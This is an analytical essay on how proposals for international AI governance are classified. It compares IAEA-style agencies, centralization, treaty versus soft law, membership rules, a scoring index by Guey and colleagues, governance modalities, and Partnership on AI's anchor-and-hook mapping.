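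Other critics point to the lack of agreement about AI's risks. The bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about what nuclear weapons could do, and AI has had no comparable event. Belfield expects independent tests of models to supply the missing evidence, but admits that the risks of future generations are less clear than those of current ones. Hatz cites Chesterman, among others, for this objection and for the difficulty of controlling software, yet Chesterman proposed an agency anyway. The lack of agreement most affects functions that constrain states. Governments that disagree about catastrophic risk could still agree to report accidents to one another.

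Critics and defenders also disagree about the IAEA's record. Wasil points to its problems with enforcement, while Belfield writes that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for violations. Both can be right, because an agency can detect a violation without being able to make a state stop. Maas and Villalobos add that an agency like the IAEA is only as strong as the treaties and incentives behind it. Belfield offers states an incentive by tying membership to the supply of chips, whereas the OpenAI proposal, as Maas and Villalobos describe it, gives them no reason to let inspectors in.

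### Advisers instead of inspectors

Stewart would copy the IAEA's advisory missions on nuclear regulation, which the agency runs as an independent third party through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service. An AI version could send experts to review a country's regulators and its protections against the theft of powerful models. It would not have to count chips or find hidden copies of a model, so the main technical objections to safeguards do not apply.

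Advisers would suit states that, according to Ho and colleagues, need advice more than verification. A government determined to cheat could decline the visit or ignore the advice. None of the four agencies in the table clearly includes the kind of help Stewart recommends, which suggests that these proposals draw mostly on other parts of the IAEA.

### What speakers meant in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, called on states to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, she wanted the United States and China to reach an understanding about the technology's future, but named no agency or function. The IAEA is a poor match for this call because it checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. An understanding between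 Washington and Beijing would be closer to the bilateral treaties through which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals.

A few days later, 22 leaders and ministers made a more specific request in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They did not mention the IAEA. The IAEA also sets standards, but none of the IAEA functions that writers on AI usually cite closely resembles convening states when a threshold is crossed.

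"Enable verification" could mean that an institution develops methods that states then use on one another, or that it sends its own inspectors. Quadratín's *Plantean ante la ONU crear organismo internacional para supervisar la IA* (2026), a Mexican news report, paraphrased it as verifying compliance, which made the proposed body sound more like the IAEA than its sponsors had. The report also noted that the United States and China had not initially signed.

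Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian political scientist, instead took the label to mean a body that would control the spread of AI. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he called such a body unlikely because the secrecy of advanced work and the number of users would make a comprehensive ban practically impossible to verify. This objection does not rule out a body that checks a few developers. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

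UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an IAEA for AI in 2023 but used the comparison differently in November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), he asked states at a summit in Barbados to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements as suggested starting points.

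The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was comparing AI to nuclear energy as a regulated industry, so his comparison belongs in Hatz's fourth area (domestic safety regulation), while A-Baki's belongs in the second (security and strategy).

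Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, came out against global control of AI that summer in an interview with RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Altman published a new plan the same summer, which included independent testing and a US-led body, according to Constantin's *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026). His 2023 proposal also involved testing, but by an international authority. Comparing the two plans only by function would make them look similar and obscure the change in who would be in charge.

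### A rule for describing these proposals

A description of a proposed agency should state what the agency would do, to whom or to what, and what would happen to anyone who refused. If the proposer has not specified one of these, the description should call it unstated and not fill the gap with whatever the IAEA does. The author and year are safer than an abbreviation for identifying the proposal. Applied to five of the proposals above, the rule gives:

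- Chesterman (2021): sets safety standards, traces those responsible for rogue AI and warns states of emergencies; enforces its rules in stages, with the penalties unstated.
- Altman and others (2023): inspects and tests superintelligent systems and can restrict their deployment; who writes the standards is unstated.
- Marcus and Reuel (2023): convenes experts and develops tools; any power over states or companies is unstated.
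- Belfield (2024): sets standards, monitors companies and data centres, and promotes research and access; states that do not comply lose access to advanced chips under a separate agreement.
- The leaders' call (2026): sets standards, enables verification and convenes states at capability thresholds; who inspects, and what happens after a violation, are unstated.

A precedent can still help if the proposer names the relevant part of it. A government can tell roughly what it would be agreeing to if the proposal is for "advisory missions like the IAEA's, for AI regulators" or "a reserve of computing power, like the IAEA's fuel bank".

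## How are proposals sorted by centralization, legal force and membership?

Institutions with the same function can differ in who runs them, whether their rules are binding, and which states may join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes several candidates for setting standards for advanced AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission already have a joint committee on AI, and each country's ISO member can be a public or a private body. Kristina Fort recommends that national AI safety institutes write the standards instead. She expects their expertise to make them faster, though some people may see them as less legitimate. States could also found the certifying organization that Trager and colleagues propose, either inside or outside the United Nations.

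A functional typology puts both voluntary ISO standards and schemes that certify countries under standards. But a company can usually ignore a voluntary ISO standard, while a country that failed to get certified could lose export markets. Other typologies therefore sort institutions by form instead of function.

### Five distinctions

Tallberg and colleagues suggest five distinctions for mapping AI rules above the national level:

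- Horizontal rules cover many policy areas, as the OECD AI Principles do, and vertical rules cover one. A protocol on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, would be vertical.
- Authority is centralized if one institution is at the core of a regime, and decentralized if several overlap.
- Rules can be hard law, as the EU's AI Act is, or soft law.
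- Public rules come from states and international organizations, while private rules come from companies or from standards bodies such as the engineers' association IEEE.
- Some rules cover military AI, and others cover only civilian uses.

On these measures, they found in 2023 that AI governance was heavily decentralized, mostly soft and mainly public. It was mixed in scope and covered both military and civilian AI.

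These distinctions sometimes overlap. Rules that companies write for themselves are usually private and not legally binding, though a private standard can become binding later. Roberts and colleagues note that the draft EU AI Act relied on standards bodies to work out some of its more value-laden requirements. The line between military and civilian AI is also hard to draw for general-purpose systems, because one breakthrough can bring both economic and military advantages.

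None of the five distinctions concerns who may join, because Tallberg and colleagues are classifying rules. Rules apply to people, but institutions also have members, so anyone comparing institutions has to add membership to the list.

### Would one central body be better?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define centralization as the degree to which a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is near the centralized end of this range, and the environment is much further from it. They drew six considerations from the history of other international regimes.

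| Consideration | Which way it points | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For a central body | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules |
| Efficiency and participation | For | Hundreds of environmental agreements, some overlapping, mean separate meetings, reports and secretariats |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
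| Breadth against depth | Against | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping, or choosing the venue that suits you | Depends on design | Developed countries moved intellectual property talks from one UN body to another and then to the WTO |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Many separate trade treaties eventually came together in the WTO, but it took decades |

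Hydrofluorocarbons illustrate a risk of having no central authority. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to use these gases because they spare the ozone layer, although they are potent greenhouse gases. States took decades to resolve this contradiction.

The evidence that centralized institutions are slow is weaker than it looks. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. But both rounds belong to the same trade regime, so the comparison mainly suggests that larger groups negotiate more slowly. The Uruguay Round also created the WTO, which is their main example of a powerful central body.

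Centralization could either increase or reduce the risk of regulatory capture, in which the regulated gain control of the regulator. Lobbyists can win over one institution more easily than several, but in a decentralized system only powerful actors can send people to every forum.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to reform and would obstruct better efforts. In the meantime, they would monitor whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to. LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a later book, extends the concern about brittleness beyond central bodies and argues that many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to changes in AI, international law and politics.

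They also warn that structure may be the wrong thing to argue about. States that lead in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare have broadly opposed limits on them, and a new central institution would not change their interests.

### Roberts and colleagues' case for the existing institutions

By 2024 the debate included more specific proposals. Roberts and colleagues consider a single powerful agency, a handful of new specialized bodies (an IPCC for AI, a CERN for AI), and a stronger version of the existing regime complex. They judge the legitimacy of each by whether it helps states and others coordinate for mutual benefit and whether it makes decisions democratically.

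Roberts and colleagues think a single agency would improve coordination by reducing the friction between overlapping institutions. But AI affects so many sectors that the agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to what private companies are developing. A handful of specialized bodies would be less rigid, but each would add to the many institutions that already exist. In a regime complex, states can make progress in one forum while talks in another are stuck. Roberts and colleagues suggest strengthening the present regime complex by having institutions align their targets, share more information, form partnerships and create ways to resolve conflicts.

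The two models are more evenly matched on democratic grounds. A new UN body would have a mandate from member states that the institutions in a regime complex probably couldn't match, but large technology companies would have strong commercial reasons to try to capture it. More kinds of people can be heard in a regime complex, though civil society groups with little money can't attend every forum.

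They prefer the regime complex, with an expert body to supply common goals. The OECD could fill this role for economic and social questions as a stopgap. Some states might ignore an organization based mainly in Europe, so the G20 could delegate the work to the OECD, as it has done with parts of international tax policy.

Their main precedent is climate governance. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a meaningful global agreement, the emphasis shifted from a central bargain to action at many levels, including action by local governments and companies.

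### The case for a centre

The climate precedent is less decentralized than this account suggests. Climate policy has the IPCC and a near-universal treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Cihon and colleagues point out that several other organizations have tried to cut emissions within their own remits, often because the parties to that convention asked them to. Climate is therefore a precedent for decentralized action around a central treaty, which AI lacks.

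A stronger regime complex might also need some of the centralization it is meant to avoid. Roberts and colleagues want conflicts between institutions resolved, but a body can settle such a dispute only if both sides accept its authority. They also describe how four organizations write AI standards, which lets companies choose the one they prefer. This kind of forum shopping tends to favour powerful actors. The United States led most of the successful cases that Cihon and colleagues cite, although campaigners also used forum shopping to secure a treaty banning landmines.

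The objection about unprecedented powers applies to an agency that covers all of AI. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body could handle a few linked issues, such as high-risk military uses or large-scale computing. Roberts and colleagues themselves observe that so few places can build advanced AI that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, leaving aside whether others would consider it legitimate.

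The value of gradual progress in most forums depends on how dangerous one thinks advanced AI is. Such progress is worth having if each badly governed system can do only limited harm, but it would not protect anyone from a catastrophe caused by a single reckless project elsewhere. Many of the researchers covered by *International Agreements on AI Safety* consider existing efforts insufficient, partly because they are often voluntary or vague.

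The regime complex seems the better choice for questions such as fairness or consumer protection, since countries can have different rules without endangering one another. The case for a central body is much stronger for the few largest training runs, but its supporters still have to explain why rival states would agree to it.

### Legal force

*International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals made since 2023 and finds a fairly clear split. People who want to regulate AI trained with more than a set amount of computation mostly want a treaty. Others think states won't ratify one soon enough and would rather coordinate existing initiatives through soft law.

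The treaty proposals set very different thresholds for regulation. Miotti and Wasil would regulate models trained with more than 10²¹ operations, Tolga Bilge those above 10²³, and the campaign group PauseAI those above 10²⁵. The highest threshold is ten thousand times the lowest. All three proposals count as hard law, so that label doesn't indicate how much AI development a proposal would affect.

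Some supporters of a multilateral treaty would accept a bilateral one as a first step. PauseAI's priority is to involve the United States and China, followed by the EU.

Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention because a separate treaty for each issue could fragment the law. The convention's obligations could be precise where states have the will and the technical knowledge, and looser elsewhere. To keep the whole convention from staying loose, Villalobos and Maas would list the planned protocols and their negotiating timelines at the start, and specify early on how to verify compliance. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want a framework convention and list nine possible protocols.

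Treaties are slow to change, but a treaty's compute threshold may need frequent revision because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given model needs. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties to their treaty reconsider its threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler think that revisions could be needed every couple of months. The EU's AI Act assigns revisions to an office of the European Commission. A treaty could also delegate them, but states would then have less control over a rule that binds them.

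The argument for existing initiatives is mostly about feasibility. The United States, China and the EU compete with one another and regulate AI differently, and negotiating and ratifying a treaty is laborious. Klein and Patrick expect short-term progress to come from declarations and other non-binding agreements, which might lead to binding ones. Roberts and colleagues add that states have been slow to ratify Council of Europe conventions, and that some states outside the Council have refused to ratify them because they had no part in drafting them.

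Legal force is also a poor measure of the pressure on states to comply. The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but it puts few legal obligations on its members. The organization that Trager and colleagues propose might not need a treaty, and they mention ISO and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, as possible models. Yet countries without a certificate would face trade restrictions. It is clearer to record separately whether an instrument is binding and what happens to a state that ignores it.

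### Clubs, regions and universal bodies

A club admits states that share certain values or have a certain capability. The Global Partnership on AI, for instance, was founded in 2020 around human rights and its members' shared democratic values. Regional bodies, such as the African Union, select members by geography. Universal bodies, such as UNESCO, are open to almost any state.

States designing an institution usually have to trade wide participation (breadth) against strict, ambitious commitments (depth). The Paris Agreement shows the drawback of favoring breadth. Its negotiators settled on a system of pledges and reviews so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. The United States later withdrew anyway, leaving the other parties with an agreement that had been weakened to include it.

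Dividing a subject into parts can ease the trade-off. For autonomous weapons, Cihon and colleagues cite a suggestion for separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use. A powerful state that would reject a full package might ratify one or two of these. The trade-off can also weaken over time. Successful regimes, such as those for trade and the ozone layer, tend to gain members and strengthen their commitments as they develop.

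The best membership for an AI institution depends on its function. A small club could cover most frontier development, but only if it included both the United States and China, and requiring members to share democratic values would rule that out. Sharing the benefits of AI calls for wide membership because most intended recipients have no frontier developers. Roberts and colleagues see signs of two separate systems forming, since China does not belong to the Global Partnership on AI and no Chinese company belongs to the Partnership on AI, an industry-led group.

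### A worked coding of fifteen cases

Guey and colleagues turned some of these ideas into scores. Besides each case's entry rule, they record its breadth, from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body, and its formalization, the five-point score for features such as a budget and a secretariat. They also mark how much each founding text emphasizes seven families of principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Five of these marks go into an index of orientation:

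orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Negative scores indicate a focus on rights and safety, and positive scores a focus on sovereignty and development. The table below gives the results and adds a column for each case's type. WAICO is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

| Case | What it is | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization |
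|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Proposed organization | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | Declaration | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Declaration | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Soft law | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Forum and expert panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
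| ASEAN guide | Regional guidance | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Seoul summit | Declaration | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | Declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Partnership of states | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | Soft law | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI Safety Institutes | Network of public bodies | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
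| G7 Hiroshima Process | Code of conduct | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Statute | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The EU AI Act scores −2 for orientation, the lowest possible total. The paper's table gives only the totals for orientation, but a text can score −2 only with full marks for rights and safety and zero for the other three: (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2. The Act also gets all five points for formalization, and 0.33 for breadth because it is regional.

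### Testing the scores

The index is lopsided because it adds three principles and subtracts only two, so its scores can run from −2 to +3. A text that fully emphasized all five principles would score +1, not 0, and would wrongly appear to favour sovereignty and development. UNESCO's Recommendation also scores +1.

Averaging each side, by dividing the first bracket by three and the second by two, would fix this. Scores would then run from −1 to +1, with 0 for a balanced text. WAICO's total of +2.0 could come from several combinations of marks, but all of them give a corrected score between +0.50 and +0.67, so it stays well on the same side. UNESCO's Recommendation moves towards the middle. Its corrected score is between 0 and +0.17 if it has full marks for rights, as its emphasis on human rights suggests.

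The correction therefore supports the main finding of Guey and colleagues, who argue that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine membership open to all with a focus on sovereignty and development. But the finding depends on small scoring judgments. UNESCO's Recommendation is also open to all, and it scores only half a point below the Chinese initiative on the original index. A second coder could close that gap by changing one mark by one step, and Guey and colleagues have not yet tested whether coders agree.

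They also report that bodies with a values test lean towards rights and safety, while those open to all lean the other way. All four cases with a values test have negative scores, and none of the four open cases does. However, two of the open cases are China's own, and the UN's dialogue and panel score 0. Regional bodies and clubs fall on both sides, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

For regional bodies, the breadth score seems to record the type of membership rather than the number of member states. The African Union has 55 members and ASEAN has 11, yet both score 0.33, as does the EU. The score is therefore unsuitable for testing whether bodies with more members have weaker rules.

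The formalization score does not measure legal force or depth. The non-binding OECD Principles score 4, the same as the Council of Europe's treaty. The Global Partnership on AI also scores 4, although Roberts and colleagues thought it had made little progress towards agreement on meaningful governance measures.

The score also depends heavily on the type of case. All four declarations score 1 or 2, while the treaty, the statute and the two soft-law texts adopted by standing organizations score 3 or more. A declaration has little need for a budget or voting rules, so a low score doesn't mean it has failed to develop. It would be fairer to compare organizations with organizations and texts with texts.

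WAICO's score of 1 was fair when it was coded in June 2026, because WAICO was still a proposal, but it is now out of date. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July. The agreement provides for a Council and a Secretariat, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

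### Three proposals on three dimensions

Miotti and Wasil's treaty, Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, and Klein and Patrick's regime complex would all set rules for powerful AI and check compliance in some way, but their forms have little in common.

| Proposal | Centralization | Legal force | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | High: one organization for monitoring, enforcement and research | Hard | Presumably open to all, as a UN treaty |
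| Trager and colleagues | Medium: one body certifies states, and national regulators oversee companies | Unsettled: a treaty may not be necessary, but trade restrictions follow | Certification depends on a state's AI rules |
| Klein and Patrick | Low: several institutions share each function | Mostly soft at first | Varies by institution |

Because the treaty requires both breadth and depth, it is probably the hardest of the three to achieve. Its threshold of 10²¹ operations is also the lowest mentioned above, so more developers in more countries would have reason to oppose it.

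The certification scheme does not fit any of the entry rules that Guey and colleagues use, because a state would qualify by regulating AI well, whatever its values, region or technical capability. An extra category for entry by conduct would cover it. Unlike a values test or open membership, this rule could admit both democracies and autocracies while still setting conditions.

Klein and Patrick's proposal consists of many institutions, so it has no single position on any of the three dimensions. A UN agency within it would be open to all states, unlike a club of like-minded states working on the same function, and one could have binding rules before the other. Each institution therefore needs its own row in the table.

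## What do frameworks built on actors and instruments add?

Many of the rules that AI companies follow come from outside international institutions. A company decides who may use its model, a standards body writes a procedure for managing risk, and a parliament passes a law that foreign developers must obey if they want to sell there. Typologies of proposed international institutions mostly leave out such rules. Other frameworks classify governance by who governs and by what means.

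### Six modalities

The review article *AI and Global Governance* (Veale, Matus and Gorwa, 2023) sorts AI governance into six modalities, or means of governing. The table below adds a current example of each and the people who could enforce it.

| Modality | Current example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical codes and councils | ASEAN's guide to AI governance and ethics, extended to generative AI in 2025 | Usually nobody |
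| Industry self-governance | Agentic AI Foundation, formed in December 2025 | The companies themselves |
| Contracts and licensing | Responsible AI Licences | The rights holder |
| Standards | ISO/IEC 42001, on how organizations manage AI | Certifiers and customers, and regulators if a law relies on it |
| International agreements | Council of Europe convention on AI | The states that join, once it is in force |
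| Domestic law with effects abroad | EU AI Act | Regulators and courts |

In *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Veale and Gorwa about how each modality works. Veale thinks ethical codes have their main effect early, while people are still defining the problem. The codes address whether a model is safe, fair or transparent, but almost never who profits from it, and Veale thinks later laws adopted that framing. Codes are also easy to sign. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), nearly all countries and organizations now endorse some AI principles, but these remain aspirations until someone turns them into tests and safeguards.

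Industry self-governance depends on controlling something that other people need. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, must decide which models to host, and a cloud provider can refuse to run a customer's program. Gorwa worries that these companies are learning from scratch what social media platforms already know about moderating content.

Once a model is on other people's computers, its maker can't switch it off and has to rely on contract law or copyright to control how it is used. Responsible AI Licences let people use a model on condition that they avoid certain uses, such as discrimination. But only the rights holder, or someone it appoints, can sue over a breach, so a campaign group could not take a border agency to court for breaking such a licence.

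"Licence" can also mean a permit from the state, and permits differ in who checks the product. Under the draft AI Act, as Veale read it in 2023, developers of high-risk systems would mostly certify themselves. Private bodies check some medical devices for a fee, and a public agency must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. Anyone who codes a proposal as "licensing" should therefore also record who grants the licence and what they check first.

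Lawmakers often leave technical details to standards bodies. Veale considers these bodies good at settling technical questions, such as the shape of a plug, but badly suited to deciding who should win or lose from AI. Civil society groups rarely have the time or experts to take part, and even reading the published standards is expensive. Veale put the price of one standard at about $150 and expected the AI Act to rely on ten at once, or about $1,500 for the set.

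Some cases fit two modalities. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) describes how the Agentic AI Foundation brings together Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to develop shared tools and standards for AI agents. The foundation could be classed as industry self-governance or as standards.

The article gives international agreements only about three paragraphs because, Veale said, there was plenty of discussion in 2023 but little movement. This contrasts with the typologies of proposed institutions, most of which would need an agreement between states. Veale was more interested in a clash within Europe. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization, but the EU wanted the Council's convention to match the EU's AI Act, which treats AI as a product.

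The EU AI Act is the usual example of domestic law with effects abroad. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that its external impact looks more like experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions pursue broad goals in their own ways and learn from the results, than like the "Brussels effect". Laws can also converge slowly without a treaty. Japan created a copyright exemption for text and data mining in 2009, the UK in 2014 and the EU in 2019, and all three exemptions make it easier to train AI on other people's work.

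Copying a law doesn't automatically give a country the power to enforce it. In 2023 Brazil's draft AI law was the closest to the EU's, and Veale asked whether Brazil could make its own rules for global companies or would have to accept the rules those companies chose to follow.

The six modalities leave out some instruments. The World Bank's *Global Trends in AI Governance* lists regulatory sandboxes as a separate tool, alongside industry self-governance, soft law and hard law. In a sandbox, companies test a system under agreed conditions. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, a Brookings account of an expert discussion (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), reports that Singapore's sandbox matches companies with outside testers who look for problems such as discrimination in hiring. Singapore set this up without new legislation, so the sandbox isn't domestic law in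 the usual sense, and it isn't self-governance either.

### Who benefits?

Veale and colleagues urge people to ask who benefits from any global governance regime. The usual reason for governing AI across borders is that its effects cross them. For example, a model sold in one country may depend on data labelled by workers in another and may harm the environment in a third.

Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Veale and colleagues describe "governance as lobbying", in which a company that helps write principles gains access to senior politicians and can suggest that a law is unnecessary. The company may also influence rules in related areas, such as cloud computing.

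Gorwa gives the example of Microsoft, which endorsed the industry-led Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media soon after an AI product launch that Gorwa considered irresponsible. Gorwa doubted that the Partnership would expel or publicly criticize a member that ignored the framework. One case can't show how common this is, and Gorwa accepts that voluntary commitments can change what companies do. Still, the example suggests recording how much of a burden an instrument places on its signatories, which none of the functional schemes does.

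Veale and colleagues draw on Png's *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022) for the "paradox of participation", which Maas and Villalobos also cite. Png argues that countries of the Global South, a loose term for economically disadvantaged countries, can be present in a forum while others keep the resources, the agenda and the decisions. According to figures Png cites, 58% of AI policy frameworks were debated and developed in Europe and North America, and 1.4% in Africa.

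Inviting more African delegates would improve those percentages without necessarily changing what the forum discusses. Png lists several neglected subjects, including the working conditions of data labellers, mining for hardware minerals, the testing of unfinished products on people in poorer countries, and dependence on foreign infrastructure. Png also objects to treating these countries as passive. They can challenge rules that exclude them, contribute expertise on how risks arise locally, and develop alternatives such as cooperating with one another.

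The modalities make this argument more precise. A government can refuse to sign an international agreement, and it can join international standards work if it can afford the experts. But it has no vote on a foreign company's terms of use or in the European Parliament. A country could therefore win an equal voice at the United Nations and still have no say in many of the rules that affect its citizens.

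Civil society groups have similar difficulties. In a survey by CIVICUS, an alliance of such groups, only 17% of respondents said their organizations tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third said they would like to. A lack of resources was one of the main obstacles.

### Who drives an initiative?

Sorting by actor is older than the six modalities. Butcher and Beridze (2019), in *What is the State of Artificial Intelligence Governance Globally?*, surveyed activities in the private sector, the public sector, research and multi-stakeholder organizations, and the UN. A later scheme by Schmitt, which Natorski summarizes, also asks whether an initiative works within the existing governance architecture or creates something new. The two questions give a matrix with four cells:

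| | Existing architecture | New instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **Led by states** | G7; G20; UN expert group on autonomous weapons; Council of Europe | Global Partnership on AI; AI Partnership for Defense, a US-led group of allies |
| **Led by others** | UN; European Commission; OECD; standards bodies | Partnership on AI |

Eight of the eleven entries use the existing architecture. Schmitt inferred that both states and other actors prefer to adapt what they already have, but acknowledged that the table may omit failed attempts to create new instruments. Either way, typologies of new institutions leave out the column with most of the activity.

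In this matrix, Schmitt's "others" include international organizations whose staff act with some independence, so the rows don't match the distinction Tallberg and colleagues draw between public and private rules. The Council of Europe counts as state-led because its member states ordered its work on AI, while the OECD is in the "others" row because it took more of the initiative itself.

That distinction is hard to apply. According to Natorski, governments nominated many of the experts who drafted the OECD's AI principles, South Korea chaired the work, and intergovernmental bodies revised and adopted the text. A second coder could easily place the OECD one row higher. Initiatives also move between columns over time. The Global Partnership on AI grew out of the G7, became a separate body in 2020, and agreed in 2024 to integrate further with the OECD.

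### Do states still decide?

Natorski argues that states have the decisive voice even where companies, experts and campaigners take part, and finds evidence at three stages:

- **Agenda:** The British, South Korean and French governments prepared the AI summits of 2023 to 2025 and invited everyone else.
- **Negotiation:** The Netherlands prepared and negotiated the text for the 2023 summit on military AI before more than 2,000 delegates arrived in The Hague. States negotiated the most sensitive parts of the Council of Europe convention behind closed doors, at the request of the United States.
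- **Implementation:** The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct is meant for companies and other developers, but the G7 says that each jurisdiction may apply it in its own way.

The G77, a large group of developing countries, joined China in insisting that states lead the process for the UN's Global Digital Compact. This complicates the argument about participation, because a process that gives more power to governments of the Global South may give less to campaigners from the same countries.

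Natorski's evidence is a good reason not to treat all participants in a "multi-stakeholder" meeting as equals. But it comes from multilateral frameworks, which Natorski defines by relations among three or more states, so states were likely to be in charge of them. Company policies, contracts and most private standards fall outside the study. Natorski also reports that UN staff were very active in setting the agenda. The study leaves open whether companies could create a lasting framework of their own.

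The two accounts are therefore compatible. States control the international agreements, while companies and standards bodies write many of the detailed rules that developers follow. A government worried about a company's influence would need to look beyond the treaty negotiations.

### How do anchors and hooks work?

Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, a three-part draft toolkit published jointly with Microsoft, is meant to show how instruments depend on one another, which sorting them into kinds doesn't do.

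The "stack" arranges instruments from the most abstract, such as declarations by groups of states, through legislation, to detailed industry standards. The "map" adds a second axis for subjects such as transparency or safety, to show which subjects have many laws and few standards, or the reverse. Tanner and colleagues report that the stack grew from eight layers in 2020 to fifteen in 2025.

The third part connects the instruments on the map. An "anchor" is an instrument that provides the basis for others, and a "hook" builds on an anchor and extends it to another subject or layer. The user picks an anchor, draws lines to the instruments that build on it, and looks for missing lines. The same instrument can have both roles. For example, the Hiroshima process's reporting framework, through which developers describe how they manage risk, is an anchor for other instruments on identifying and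 managing risk. It is also a hook when someone connects it to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act.

Identifying connections like these can save companies work. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe suggested comparing a national framework with the G7 code, ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the requirements largely overlap, a company that meets one set would know how little more it must do to meet the others. Some participants said duplication hurts small organizations most.

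The method depends on judgment. Different actors may choose different anchors, and participants warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many instruments count as foundations that the label stops being useful. A line on the map also doesn't show whether anyone obeys either instrument. Large companies that sell in many countries, including Microsoft, gain when one set of paperwork satisfies several governments, which is a reason to check whether a proposed connection keeps the stricter of the two rules.

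Other recent tools use different criteria. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) piloted a way to classify more than 950 documents by the risks, actors and industry sectors they cover. Sabbah and Uziel sort instruments by the part of the technology they govern: infrastructure such as chips and data centres, the "logical" layer of models and software, or the "social" layer of applications and their uses. They acknowledge that a company such as Google operates in all three layers, so no single national or international body can oversee everything it does.

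### One safety requirement in four instruments

Developers of advanced AI are expected to assess whether their models could cause severe harm and to tell others how they manage the risk. Versions of this requirement exist at every level from the company to the G7.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who has to follow it | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policy | The developer | The developer | Up to the company, unless a law applies |
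| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | Organizations that choose to adopt it | They may lose a certificate or a customer |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | The state legislature | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | The state can seek a fine |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 governments | Developers that volunteer | No formal penalty |

The company policy is the most specific of the four. It typically sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what the developer will do if it finds them. ISO/IEC 42001 is more general and covers how an organization assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records.

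California's law, passed in 2025, links the first two. Large frontier developers must publish a safety policy, follow it, and explain how they take national and international standards into account. This makes a company's own policy legally binding. The duty may not be secure, because of what CERRE (2026) describes as an unresolved tension between such state laws and US federal policy.

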